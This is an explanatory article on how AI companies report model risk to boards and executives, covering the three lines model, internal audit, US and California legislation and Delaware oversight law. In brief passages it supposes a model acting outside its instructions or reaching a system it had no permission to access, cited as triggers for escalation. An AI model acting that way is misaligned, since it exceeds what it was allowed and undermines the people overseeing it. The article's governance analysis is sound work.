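# Reporting AI Risk to Company Boards and Executives

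## What it means to report AI risk to company leadership

Reporting AI risk to company leadership means that people inside an AI company tell its directors and senior executives how dangerous its systems might be, whether the safeguards work and what has gone wrong so far. It matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Their staff test new models for skills that would help an attacker break into computer networks or build a biological weapon, and for signs that a model acts outside its instructions. These staff are usually the first to learn of a danger, but they generally cannot postpone a launch, double the security budget or dismiss the chief executive. Directors and executives have those powers but seldom see a test result unless somebody brings it to them.

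Banks, airlines and other businesses that face serious risks developed ways to report them to leadership years ago, and most of the vocabulary used for AI risk reporting comes from those businesses. Some laws, codes of practice and voluntary agreements now provide for similar reporting at AI companies.

### Who tells whom

An engineer or safety researcher is usually the first to notice a risk, while running a test or reading the logs of a model in use. That person reports to a research lead, who reports to a manager, who reports to an officer, a senior executive with legal authority to act for the company. The chief executive heads this chain and answers to the board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive and oversees management for the company's owners. Boards assign particular subjects to small committees of their members, commonly one for audit and in some industries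 another for risk. Audit committees often consist mostly of independent directors, who are not employees and have no material business tie to the company.

Two more people work alongside the chain. The chief risk officer manages how the company finds, measures and reports its risks. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) say this officer should not also make decisions that create or accept risk, because an adviser who makes a decision has a stake in defending it. The chief audit executive runs internal audit, a team that checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks.

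Managers at each level have reasons to pass on what sounds good, so reports tend to become more favorable as they move up a company. Campos and colleagues warn that senior management may receive only a small fraction of the information relevant to its decisions. Directors are in an even worse position, which Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, describes as a principal-agent problem because the party responsible for decisions depends on another for information. Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) explains that the law makes the board responsible for overseeing risk, but its outside members work part-time and rely on executives who may tell them what they would like to hear.

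### The three lines model

The usual answer to that problem is the three lines model, which divides the work of risk management so that nobody is the only judge of their own performance. Its origins are unclear, but it spread after the financial crisis of 2007–08, when banking supervisors began to recommend it. The current version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2020), the auditors' professional association, which revised the wording in 2024. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out who would do what if an AI company adopted the model.

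The first line consists of the people who build and sell the product, and they are responsible for its risks. At a research laboratory, a research lead is responsible for the risks of a single project, a manager for those of a research area, and one executive, perhaps the chief scientific officer, for those of all research. Schuett advises against splitting that top responsibility between executives, since each may leave it to the other. If a new model turns out to be good at finding flaws in software, its developers have to measure the skill, add filters or restrict access, and tell their superiors how much danger remains.

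The second line, mainly the chief risk officer's team and the legal and compliance staff, monitors and helps the developers. These staff write the procedures, supply expertise the developers lack and challenge their conclusions. For the flaw-finding model, they would ask whether the test resembled a real attack and whether anyone had tried hard to get around the filters. But they are still part of management. According to the IIA, such staff are "never fully independent from management", even where the risk officer has a direct line to the board.

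Internal audit, the third line, examines the other two. Auditors might pull the test records, interview the people who ran the tests, and find that the team skipped a step required by the written procedure. They report this to the board, normally through the audit committee. To protect their independence, the IIA has the board hire and fire the chief audit executive, approve the audit plan and its budget, and meet with the executive without managers present. Auditors also don't vouch for any activity they run now or ran recently.

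Outside auditors and evaluators add another check. The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, arranges its safeguards in much the same order, judging by Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The model is popular, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% of the 14,518 respondents said that their organisation followed it. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. For example, a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. However, the sample was small, and perceived risk may differ from actual risk.

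Critics have also listed ways in which the model failed at banks. The people taking the risks profited from them, the monitors lacked the independence or knowledge to challenge them, and the auditors were limited by their own training. When three groups share responsibility, each can also assume that another is handling the problem. The monitors may not realise that they see only what the developers choose to show them, which directly affects reporting. Schuett regards these as faults of execution and defends the model on grounds of plausibility. That is a fair defence, but an AI company that adopts the three lines is still following a convention that has not been proven to work.

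### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett thinks that, of the three lines, frontier developers most conspicuously lacked the auditors. He argues that while the risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, the board also needs the audit chief to tell it how far to trust the risk officer, for instance by reporting that the method behind the estimate is flawed. Without such reports, the board has no way to judge whether to discount the estimate.

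He expects three benefits. First, auditors could find practices that seem sound when described but fail in use. The people who test a model often built it and want to ship it, and a company that has promised to pause when its safeguards are inadequate has a financial incentive to judge them adequate. An auditor who sits in on meetings and reads the documents may notice when a team is following procedures only as a formality. Second, the board would get information from a source that executives do not control. Third, an engineer who believes that a research lead is hiding a dangerous result could report it to someone outside the chain of command but still inside the company, so that sensitive details need not leak.

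Schuett acknowledges several problems with audit. It adds friction, and he estimates that a serious finding could delay a release by weeks or months. Senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. The benefits also depend on the individuals involved, and few people know both auditing and frontier AI. He concludes that companies should manage these problems rather than go without audit. That seems right, but the shortage of qualified people is significant, because an auditor who cannot tell a weak cyber test from a strong one will certify the weak one.

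What auditors examine matters as much as whether a company has them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish audits of the model itself, of the systems around it (access controls, monitoring and incident response) and of governance (who decides on a release and on what information). Governance audits cost the least and stay valid longest, but they can miss problems in the technical systems. Equifax, the American credit bureau, had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 and still left a known software flaw unpatched, which intruders then exploited. Model audits examine the source of the danger most directly, but their findings quickly become outdated as people discover new ways around the safeguards.

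When Schuett wrote, he found no public evidence that any frontier developer had an internal audit team, apart from the general ones at the big technology companies. That has begun to change. An undated OpenAI job advertisement for an *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader* describes building internal audit "from the ground up". It gives technology, cybersecurity, finance, compliance, operations and data as examples of the risks the team would cover. Model safety is not among these examples, although the post is for operations and compliance.

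Outside assessors have independence that employees cannot match, but they usually see less. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors" in the company. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. An internal auditor working on the IIA's terms would start with unrestricted access to people and records, which is the main reason to have both internal auditors and outside assessors.

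### What a useful report contains

Directors don't have time to read test logs, so someone has to choose what goes into the report. The natural starting point is the company's safety framework, a published document that explains how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. Campos and colleagues propose pairing a measure of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test, with a measure of the safeguards' strength, such as how often users get past them. Each measure has a threshold, and if the danger reaches its threshold, the safeguards must meet theirs. In their fictional example, if a model reaches 60% on a set of hacking problems called Cybench, the company must have a specified level of security, chosen to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

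A report to company leadership should give each test result beside its threshold, along with the status of the safeguard that the threshold requires. It should include earlier results, because a single score doesn't show a trend. It should also state the number of tasks in the test and how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's best performance. Campos and colleagues want tests that estimate the upper bound of what a model can do, since a test run with little effort understates the model's abilities.

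The report should next describe each incident, how serious it was, and whether the company has fixed the cause. Each fix needs an owner and a due date, and overdue fixes should be listed separately. Much of this information can come from a risk register, a running list of the company's risks that records the person responsible for each one, its level before and after safeguards, and the plan of action, but the register doesn't replace the report. Schuett warns of "assurance fatigue" in boards that receive uncoordinated reports from every team that provides assurance, and recommends combining the reports where possible.

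The report should include staff objections, which are easy to leave out because they do not fit a chart. Bad news gets softened as it moves up a company, and a disagreement between a researcher and a manager tends to reach the board as the manager's conclusion. It is safer to quote the objection in the researcher's words, followed by management's reply. The report should end with the decision its readers are being asked to make, such as whether to approve a release, delay it or pay for something, because directors who receive a report only "for information" have no proposal to reject.

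### Periodic reports and escalation

A periodic report is due on a fixed date, whether or not anything has gone wrong. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a commitment by G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, to produce detailed test results for its most advanced models at least every six months and share them with its Frontier AI Governance Board and its executive leadership committee. The Governance Board consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel, so this commitment covers reporting to executives but not to a board of directors.

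Escalation, by contrast, means passing a problem to a higher level as soon as it meets a condition the company set beforehand, such as a score crossing a threshold or a model reaching a system it had no permission to access. Companies need this because AI development moves faster than most reporting schedules. Gomez and colleagues use a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so more than one can fall between two half-yearly reports.

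Neither arrangement can replace the other. Escalation catches a sudden event only if someone foresaw it, and a slow deterioration may never meet the conditions for escalation. A periodic report can show the deterioration if it includes the trend, but it may come too late in an emergency.

### An invented example

A hypothetical company's safety framework sets a danger threshold of 50% on a cyber test, and a model that scores above it can't be released without stronger safeguards. The company's best model scored 31% last quarter. Its successor scored 44% this quarter, and management wants to release it. The company also logged seven incidents this quarter, two of which are still not fixed after 60 days. One safety researcher objects to the release.

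The draft report to the board contains the true statement "All models are below threshold." A director who reads it will probably turn to the next item.

Including the earlier score lets leaders see how quickly the result is approaching the threshold. The score rose 13 points in a 13-week quarter, or about a point a week, and is now 6 points below the threshold. If the next model improves by the same amount, it will score 57%. At a steady pace, the score will reach the threshold in about six weeks, seven weeks before the next quarterly report. If the stronger safeguards take three months to build, the company is already late in starting.

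Two scores are weak evidence of a trend, and a careful report would include that caveat. If the test has 100 independent tasks, the latest score of 44% has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 / 100) ≈ 0.097), so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 34% and 54%. The rise may be partly luck, and the model may already be over the threshold. Either possibility is more useful for the board to know than the word "below" alone, and both are reasons to run a longer test before the release, which would be inexpensive.

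"Seven incidents, five repaired" doesn't tell the board what the two open cases concern. If they involve the monitoring that is supposed to catch misuse, the company is about to release a stronger model with weaker monitoring. The researcher who objected may have noticed this or may be wrong, and the board cannot tell without reading the objection. A better draft would give both scores and the margin of error, name the owners of the two late repairs, attach the objection, and ask the directors to choose between releasing now and waiting until the repairs and a second test are complete.

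### Four separate duties

Discussions of this subject often run together four things that a rule might demand. The invented company shows how far apart they are.

A duty to inform the board requires someone to deliver a report. Unless the rule also prescribes what the report must contain, the company meets this duty once the board receives it, even if it includes a misleading sentence. The duty does not oblige the directors to respond.

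The people who receive these reports have a duty of oversight. Directors have to set up a flow of information, pay attention to it and follow up on what they learn. A board that learned of the two late repairs and never asked about them again would be failing in that duty. According to Gomez and colleagues, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report the results of their risk-management assessments to the management body (the European term for roughly the board and top executives) or an equivalent body, and that body is responsible for oversight.

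Certification means that a named executive signs a statement that the company has met a requirement. The signatory will want to know what evidence supports the statement, but the value of certification depends on the statement's wording. A chief executive could sign "all models are below threshold" in good faith even if the board had not been told of every test result, overdue repair and staff objection. A statement that the board had been told of all of them would be much harder to sign without checking.

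Personal liability means that an individual can be penalized with a fine, a ban from the industry, damages or, in extreme cases, prison. Any of the other duties can exist without it. A regulator may fine a company for a missing report without penalizing any executive, and an executive may sign a statement that carries no penalty beyond embarrassment. Whoever writes a liability rule also has to decide what the person is liable for, since lying to the board, ignoring a warning and presiding over a disaster that nobody foresaw are different kinds of fault.

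Liability can also discourage reporting. Schuett observes that executives and senior researchers may resist internal audit if they fear it will expose flaws in their work, especially if they can be held personally liable for mistakes. If executives are liable only for risks they knew about, they have a reason to avoid finding out. Under such a rule, the invented company's chief executive could avoid liability by never asking what last quarter's score was.

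## Why lawmakers want company leaders to answer for AI risk

Lawmakers could regulate frontier models directly, for example by setting a test score above which no company may release one. Some have instead proposed rules that work through the people who run the company, or have combined the two approaches. The argument for making leaders answerable has five steps:

1. The people who see a risk are seldom the people who decide what to do about it.
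2. Only leaders can stop a release or pay for a repair.
3. A leader who has received a warning can no longer plead ignorance.
4. A personal stake offsets the commercial pressure to go ahead.
5. A state with few technical experts can require a process more easily than it can judge a model.

Legislators have made parts of this argument in committee papers, hearings and press statements, often to support some other measure. Other parts come from scholars, and some of the links between the parts are inferences.

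### Who sees the risk and who can act on it

California passed SB 53, a frontier AI law, in 2025. In its analysis of the bill for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee wanted "those closest to the development of this technology" to feel comfortable raising concerns. It described whistleblowers as often the last line of defence when a company puts growth or profit ahead of public welfare. The bill's sponsors and their allies told the committee that AI researchers and engineers will likely be the first to know of a serious danger, but that their contracts may prevent them from reporting it.

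These are reasons to protect employees. The bill also required companies to pass employees' anonymous warnings to officers and directors every quarter. Neither the committee's comments on whistleblowing nor the law's findings, which support transparency and whistleblower protection, give a separate reason for this requirement. The likely reason, though this is an inference, is that a warning achieves little if it reaches only people who have no power to act on it.

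The law also protects fewer people than the argument suggests. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only a select group of employees can use a company's internal channel to report catastrophic risks, although all employees can probably use it to report violations of the law. An engineer who notices a danger while working on something else may fall outside that group.

California lawmakers had earlier tried to place responsibility directly on people with the power to act. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required each developer to designate senior personnel to ensure compliance, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). A stricter draft on the legislative tracker LegiPlex required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual certification under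 penalty of perjury.

For now, only a company's leaders can stop a release. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would change this. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Leaders would still control the budget and the staff, so only they could order most repairs. They would also usually learn of a problem before the Secretary did.

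### Knowledge and a personal stake

Legal blame often depends on what someone knew. In October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards when it "knew, or had reason to know" that its agent could hack. A dated report to the chief executive would be good evidence that the company knew. The phrase "had reason to know" would make it harder for executives to escape blame by not asking about the risk.

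However, a warning removes a director's excuse of ignorance only if it is prominent and clear. If the hacking result appears only in an appendix to a 200-page board paper, the director can plausibly claim to have missed it.

The senators put more weight on incentives. Murphy said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time". MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported that Hawley told a Senate hearing that companies facing liability would "maybe" pay more attention to how they develop and train their agents. He said he was willing to "go out on a limb" with this prediction, so his argument rests on common sense rather than evidence.

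The claim that commercial pressure exists has better support. The Assembly committee opened its analysis of SB 1047 with a June 2024 letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies wrote that these companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". In the same sentence, they added that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were sufficient to change this. The letter therefore supports the claim about commercial pressure but casts doubt on any remedy that relies on the company's own board.

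If a personal stake is to work, the penalty also has to reach the individual executive. Hawley has described his proposal as making "the corporations liable", but a corporate fine costs shareholders more than it costs the executive who made the decision. SB 53's fines are also small. The bill's maximum civil penalty was cut from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The law's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so one maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue and will not outweigh the cost of postponing a major release.

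### Requiring a process instead of judging a model

The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate AI models without information from insiders. Merve Hickok, an AI policy expert, had told a House committee much the same in 2023, according to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026).

A government can regulate AI risk in three broad ways. It can tell companies which safeguard to install, such as a particular filter. It can set a required result, such as the maximum rate at which testers get past a company's filter. Or it can require each company to study its own risks, write a plan, follow it and keep records. Scholars call this last option management-based regulation, and food safety rules often use it. Under such rules, a food processor identifies and monitors the points where contamination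 could enter, and inspectors check that it does.

The approach suits industries, such as frontier AI, in which companies understand their operations far better than regulators do and results are hard to measure. A company can also revise its plan when the technology changes, whereas a legislature may need years to revise a statute. Newsom raised that concern when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself" (quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, July 2025).

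SB 53 largely follows this model. The Assembly committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The committee also cited the *International AI Safety Report*, which warned that early measures may prove unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. The bill's approach eases this problem because a state can require a company to examine its risks before anyone agrees on how large they are.

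But a government still needs experts to tell a sound process from a worthless one. Without them, officials can confirm little more than that a report exists and that somebody signed it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* points out that if an employee reports that a model could help create a bioweapon, someone in the attorney general's office has to understand the report, check whether it is true and decide what to do. The office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert.

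After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state draws on the industry's expertise but has independent parties check its safety claims. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill, so the law provides for less independent checking than the report recommended.

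### Objections

One objection is that some company leaders already know the risks. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and that Elon Musk of xAI warned in 2023 of "civilization destruction". Both men kept building AI anyway, and a quarterly report seems unlikely to teach them much about the danger. Hawley has complained of executives who talk about "the end of the world, but don't blame us".

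The reply to this objection is that a chief executive can believe AI may end in catastrophe without knowing that the monitoring on this month's model has been broken for 60 days. People need that specific knowledge to know what to repair. Outside directors may have neither the general belief nor the specific knowledge. Still, the objection is partly right, because a chief executive who understands the danger and proceeds anyway needs a reason to stop more than another report. In that case, reporting is useful mostly because it creates evidence and informs the directors.

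Companies can also comply only on paper, which lawyers call cosmetic compliance. A company appoints a risk officer, holds meetings and files minutes, but its decisions stay the same. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that its governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance procedures. Kierans and colleagues consider this superficial compliance a direct contributor to the disaster. A former OpenAI employee raised a similar worry about AI in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024), saying he did not trust the company to follow its own procedures. OpenAI responded that its policy protects employees' right to raise issues, which doesn't really address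 whether the company follows its procedures.

To address this problem, Kierans and colleagues want companies to record the trade-offs they made and why, since the reasoning behind a decision is harder to fake than a ticked box. That would help, but companies can invent reasons too, and exposing a false account is an auditor's job. The loss of California's audit requirement therefore matters more than it may appear.

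Fear of liability can make executives wary of auditors and keep bad news out of writing. If a memo could later appear in court, an engineer may phone instead of writing, and a manager may ask for a vaguer draft. Businesses reacted strongly to potential liability under SB 1047. CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, called the bill's requirements "confusing and infeasible", including the duty to determine that a model was safe before training it. Some of the alarm rested on a misunderstanding of perjury. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* lists this among opponents' errors. Perjury requires stating something one knows to be false, so an executive who made an honest error would not have committed it.

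Even so, people who misunderstand a penalty may stop writing things down. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by penalizing people for hiding information or failing to seek it, rather than for the bad news itself. They can also specify what a report must contain, so that a missing test result becomes a violation. Companies already have some reason to keep good records. Kierans and colleagues cite research with judges, attorneys and insurers, which found that documenting governance thoroughly can significantly reduce a company's exposure to liability. That evidence comes from nuclear security, however, and the same benefit could tempt a company to produce impressive documents for their own sake.

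Finally, a duty on leaders may replace stronger outside regulation. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that government, "not AI companies", should set binding safety standards, with mandatory independent audits. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they argued that voluntary transparency will continue to fall short without such standards. Politicians who want to avoid regulation could cite board reports as proof that the industry is supervising itself. President Donald Trump has already encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

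A law can require both internal reporting and outside rules. SB 1047 would have required companies to have responsible senior personnel and outside audits, and would have banned them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Outside rules also work better when someone inside the company has to carry them out. The danger that reporting will displace stronger rules is political, and California's experience gives the critics some support, since SB 1047 failed and a lighter bill, SB 53, passed. But Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before SB 53 existed, so the lighter bill did not cause the stronger one to fail.

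### The Senate talks on a duty of care

In September 2026 US senators discussed a rule that went beyond reporting. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described a proposal under which the Secretary of Commerce could ask AI developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, an obligation known as a duty of care. The Secretary could also send government auditors to test products. Negotiators were debating a power to block unsafe models, and companies could challenge a block in federal court. The talks involved Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

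Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". American courts have faced that question in other industries. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not defend a missing safeguard just by showing that its competitors lacked it too.

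The proposed duty would fall on the company, not on its directors personally. It could still change what directors see. A company that has to prove it took precautions needs records of its tests, safeguards and decisions, and those records could also go to the board. But part of the measure would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Depending on the wording, it could have blocked enforcement of California's requirement to report to officers and directors.

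On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week, but by September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said the parties had not agreed on a text and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

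Democrats then won both chambers, with 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 House seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Cruz has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk in the new Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI, and neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto. In early December, AP found no clear consensus on what a final bill would contain. The leading proposals it listed were federal safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reporting and transparency rules, none of which would by itself make directors or executives personally answerable.

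## The duty of directors to watch safety in Delaware law

Delaware law can already make directors personally liable for AI risk in extreme cases. Directors are bound by the law of the state where their company is incorporated, even if its offices are elsewhere. About two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, according to The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026). The state's judges developed the duty of oversight in cases about health care, ice cream, aircraft and banking, so anyone applying it to AI has to reason from those cases.

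### The Caremark ruling

Lawyers call a suit over this duty a Caremark claim, after a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes. Shareholders of Caremark, a health-care company, alleged that weak internal controls had let employees commit crimes that cost it more than $250 million in fines and civil penalties. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement and wrote that directors must assure themselves that the company has a reporting system reasonably designed to bring "timely, accurate information" to senior management and the board. He left its details to the directors' judgment.

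Directors can breach the duty by failing to set up a reasonable reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it or its warnings. Either way, liability depends on bad faith, as Matera (2026) explains in *Algorithmic Oversight*. In practice, this usually means that the directors knew they had a duty to act and deliberately did nothing. A director who reads a safety report carelessly and misses the important line has not acted in bad faith.

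### Who can sue, and why most suits fail

Directors owe this duty to the company, so people injured by its products cannot sue under it. A shareholder can sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company. Because the board normally decides whether the company sues, the shareholder must either ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile, typically because at least half of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. Showing futility requires specific facts, which the shareholder needs before the case has properly begun. Board minutes, which Delaware lets shareholders inspect for a proper purpose, are often the best source.

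Most company charters also contain an exculpation clause, which protects directors from paying damages for negligence, even gross negligence. The clause cannot cover bad faith, so shareholders have to prove bad faith. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), a Delaware Court of Chancery suit over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds, Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock observed that simple negligence is the most likely cause of a company's losses and that directors are not liable for it. He also said that Caremark claims are among the hardest to get past a motion to dismiss.

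Very few of these claims go to trial. Yehonatan Shiman wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in September 2026 that the suit over Facebook's privacy failures, which reached trial in July 2025, was perhaps the first such claim involving a director of a public company to do so. Most of what is known about the duty therefore comes from rulings made early in a case, when judges assumed the shareholders' allegations were true and decided whether they were serious enough for the case to continue.

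### Blue Bell's ice cream

The claims became more common after the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, whose only business was ice cream. In 2015 an outbreak of listeria bacteria in its plants killed three people. The company recalled all its products, closed every plant and laid off over a third of its workers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors of Food and Beverage Companies*. It then needed rescue financing that greatly diluted existing shareholders' stakes.

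The complaint alleged that increasingly serious food safety defects were found before the outbreak, but according to Mondaq, there was no record of the board ever discussing them. Blue Bell's managers dealt with food inspectors and told the directors about general operations, and the company argued that this was enough. The court disagreed, because managers can comply with inspections without the board overseeing safety. It held that a board may be acting in bad faith if it makes no effort to stay informed about a compliance issue "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation" (quoted in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019). Lawyers now call such issues "mission critical".

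### Boeing's aircraft

The Boeing case is the closest precedent for a frontier developer, because it involved a complex product, software that behaved dangerously and engineers who knew more than the board. In October 2018 and March 2019 two 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Shareholders sued, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery allowed their claim against the directors to proceed.

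Her opinion, *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, describes in unusual detail what the board lacked. No committee had direct responsibility for aircraft safety. The audit committee was supposed to oversee risk, but it concentrated on financial risk. Safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda, and the board had not told managers to report on it regularly, so directors heard about safety when managers chose to bring it up. The board also had no system for receiving employees' safety complaints.

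Boeing had safety engineers, and a federal regulator certified its aircraft. The claim still went ahead because the question was whether the directors themselves had made an effort to oversee safety. An AI company could make a similar defence by citing its safety researchers and its contacts with government testers, but on Zurn's reasoning that defence would also fail.

The shareholders also succeeded on the second kind of breach. The first crash was an unmistakable warning, but according to the complaint, the board treated it largely as a public relations problem and delayed its own investigation. The second crash came less than five months later. Boeing's board created a permanent aerospace safety committee in August 2019, after both crashes.

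The directors settled the case before trial for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety experience and to appoint an ombudsperson to hear certain employees' concerns. Because insurers covered the money, the settlement offers only modest support for the theory that a personal stake makes leaders careful. The directors did face years of litigation and a published account of their failings, though, and some of them may have minded that more than a fine.

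An AI developer could set up most of what Boeing lacked within a few months: a committee with model safety in its charter, a standing agenda item, a rule about what managers must report and a way for researchers' objections to reach directors. But a committee that exists only on paper gives directors limited protection. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* cites *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), in which the audit committee of Kandi Technologies, a maker of electric vehicle parts, had received auditors' warnings for years and failed to act on them. The court refused to treat the outward signs of oversight as a defence.

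### The duty of officers

In January 2023 the Court of Chancery confirmed that officers have a duty of oversight too. Shareholders of McDonald's had sued its former head of human resources, alleging that he ignored sexual harassment at the company and took part in it. The court held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information within their areas and to report serious warnings to the chief executive or the board. As with directors, liability requires bad faith. In March the court dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had responded to the problem once they learned of it.

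This ruling may matter more inside an AI company than the rulings about boards. Stanford Law School suggests that it applies to the chief technology officer who designs a system and the chief AI officer who approves the training plan. These officers see test results that directors don't, and one who knowingly withholds an alarming result from the board would be easier to sue than the directors who never saw it.

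### Business risk and breaking the law

Blue Bell and Boeing both operated under detailed safety regulations. Delaware judges are much more reluctant to hold directors liable when a company loses money on a bad bet without breaking any law.

The leading example is a 2009 ruling on Citigroup, which lost heavily on securities tied to subprime mortgages. Shareholders argued that the directors had ignored warnings, including a newspaper column about a housing bubble and a large mortgage lender's decision to close 229 offices. The bank had an audit and risk committee, which met 11 times in 2006 and 12 times in 2007. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claim because the warnings were signs of a worsening market, not of wrongdoing at Citigroup. He added that a judge who knows how a risky decision turned out can hardly assess whether it was reasonable when the directors made it.

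The SolarWinds case extended this caution to a technology company. Russian hackers hid malicious code in the company's software updates, affecting up to 18,000 customers, and its share price fell by almost 40%. The full board did not discuss cybersecurity between October 2018 and December 2020. One of its committees received a single briefing in February 2019 and tentatively scheduled a later discussion, but never held it.

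Glasscock still dismissed the suit. He accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for companies like SolarWinds, but the shareholders had not shown that SolarWinds broke any "positive law" (binding statutes and regulations). They relied on Securities and Exchange Commission guidance on disclosure and a New York Stock Exchange guide to cybersecurity, and he held that neither set binding rules for how a company must protect itself. The committee's one briefing counted as oversight, and that briefing had not warned of an imminent disaster. It remains an open question whether directors can ever be liable for ignoring pure business risk, though Glasscock could imagine an extreme case in which they would be. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal for his reasons in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2023).

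One briefing in about two years is a very low standard. A frontier developer whose board heard about model safety that rarely would be badly run, but if no law required more, its directors would probably win a lawsuit over their oversight.

### Which AI developers the duty covers

According to Stanford Law School, the companies closest to building self-improving AI are almost all Delaware corporations. These include Google's parent, Alphabet, and the operating companies of OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, however, is incorporated in Washington State, and Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada. Being privately held makes no legal difference, since Blue Bell was private too, but in practice a private company has fewer shareholders, and many of them are employees or large investors with little wish to sue the board.

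OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose. Delaware's statute requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. Directors' ordinary duties still apply except where the statute changes them, and it doesn't remove the duty of oversight. The statute doesn't let the public sue. Shareholders of an unlisted company can sue to enforce the balancing requirement only if they together own at least 2% of its shares, a $10 billion stake at a company worth $500 billion.

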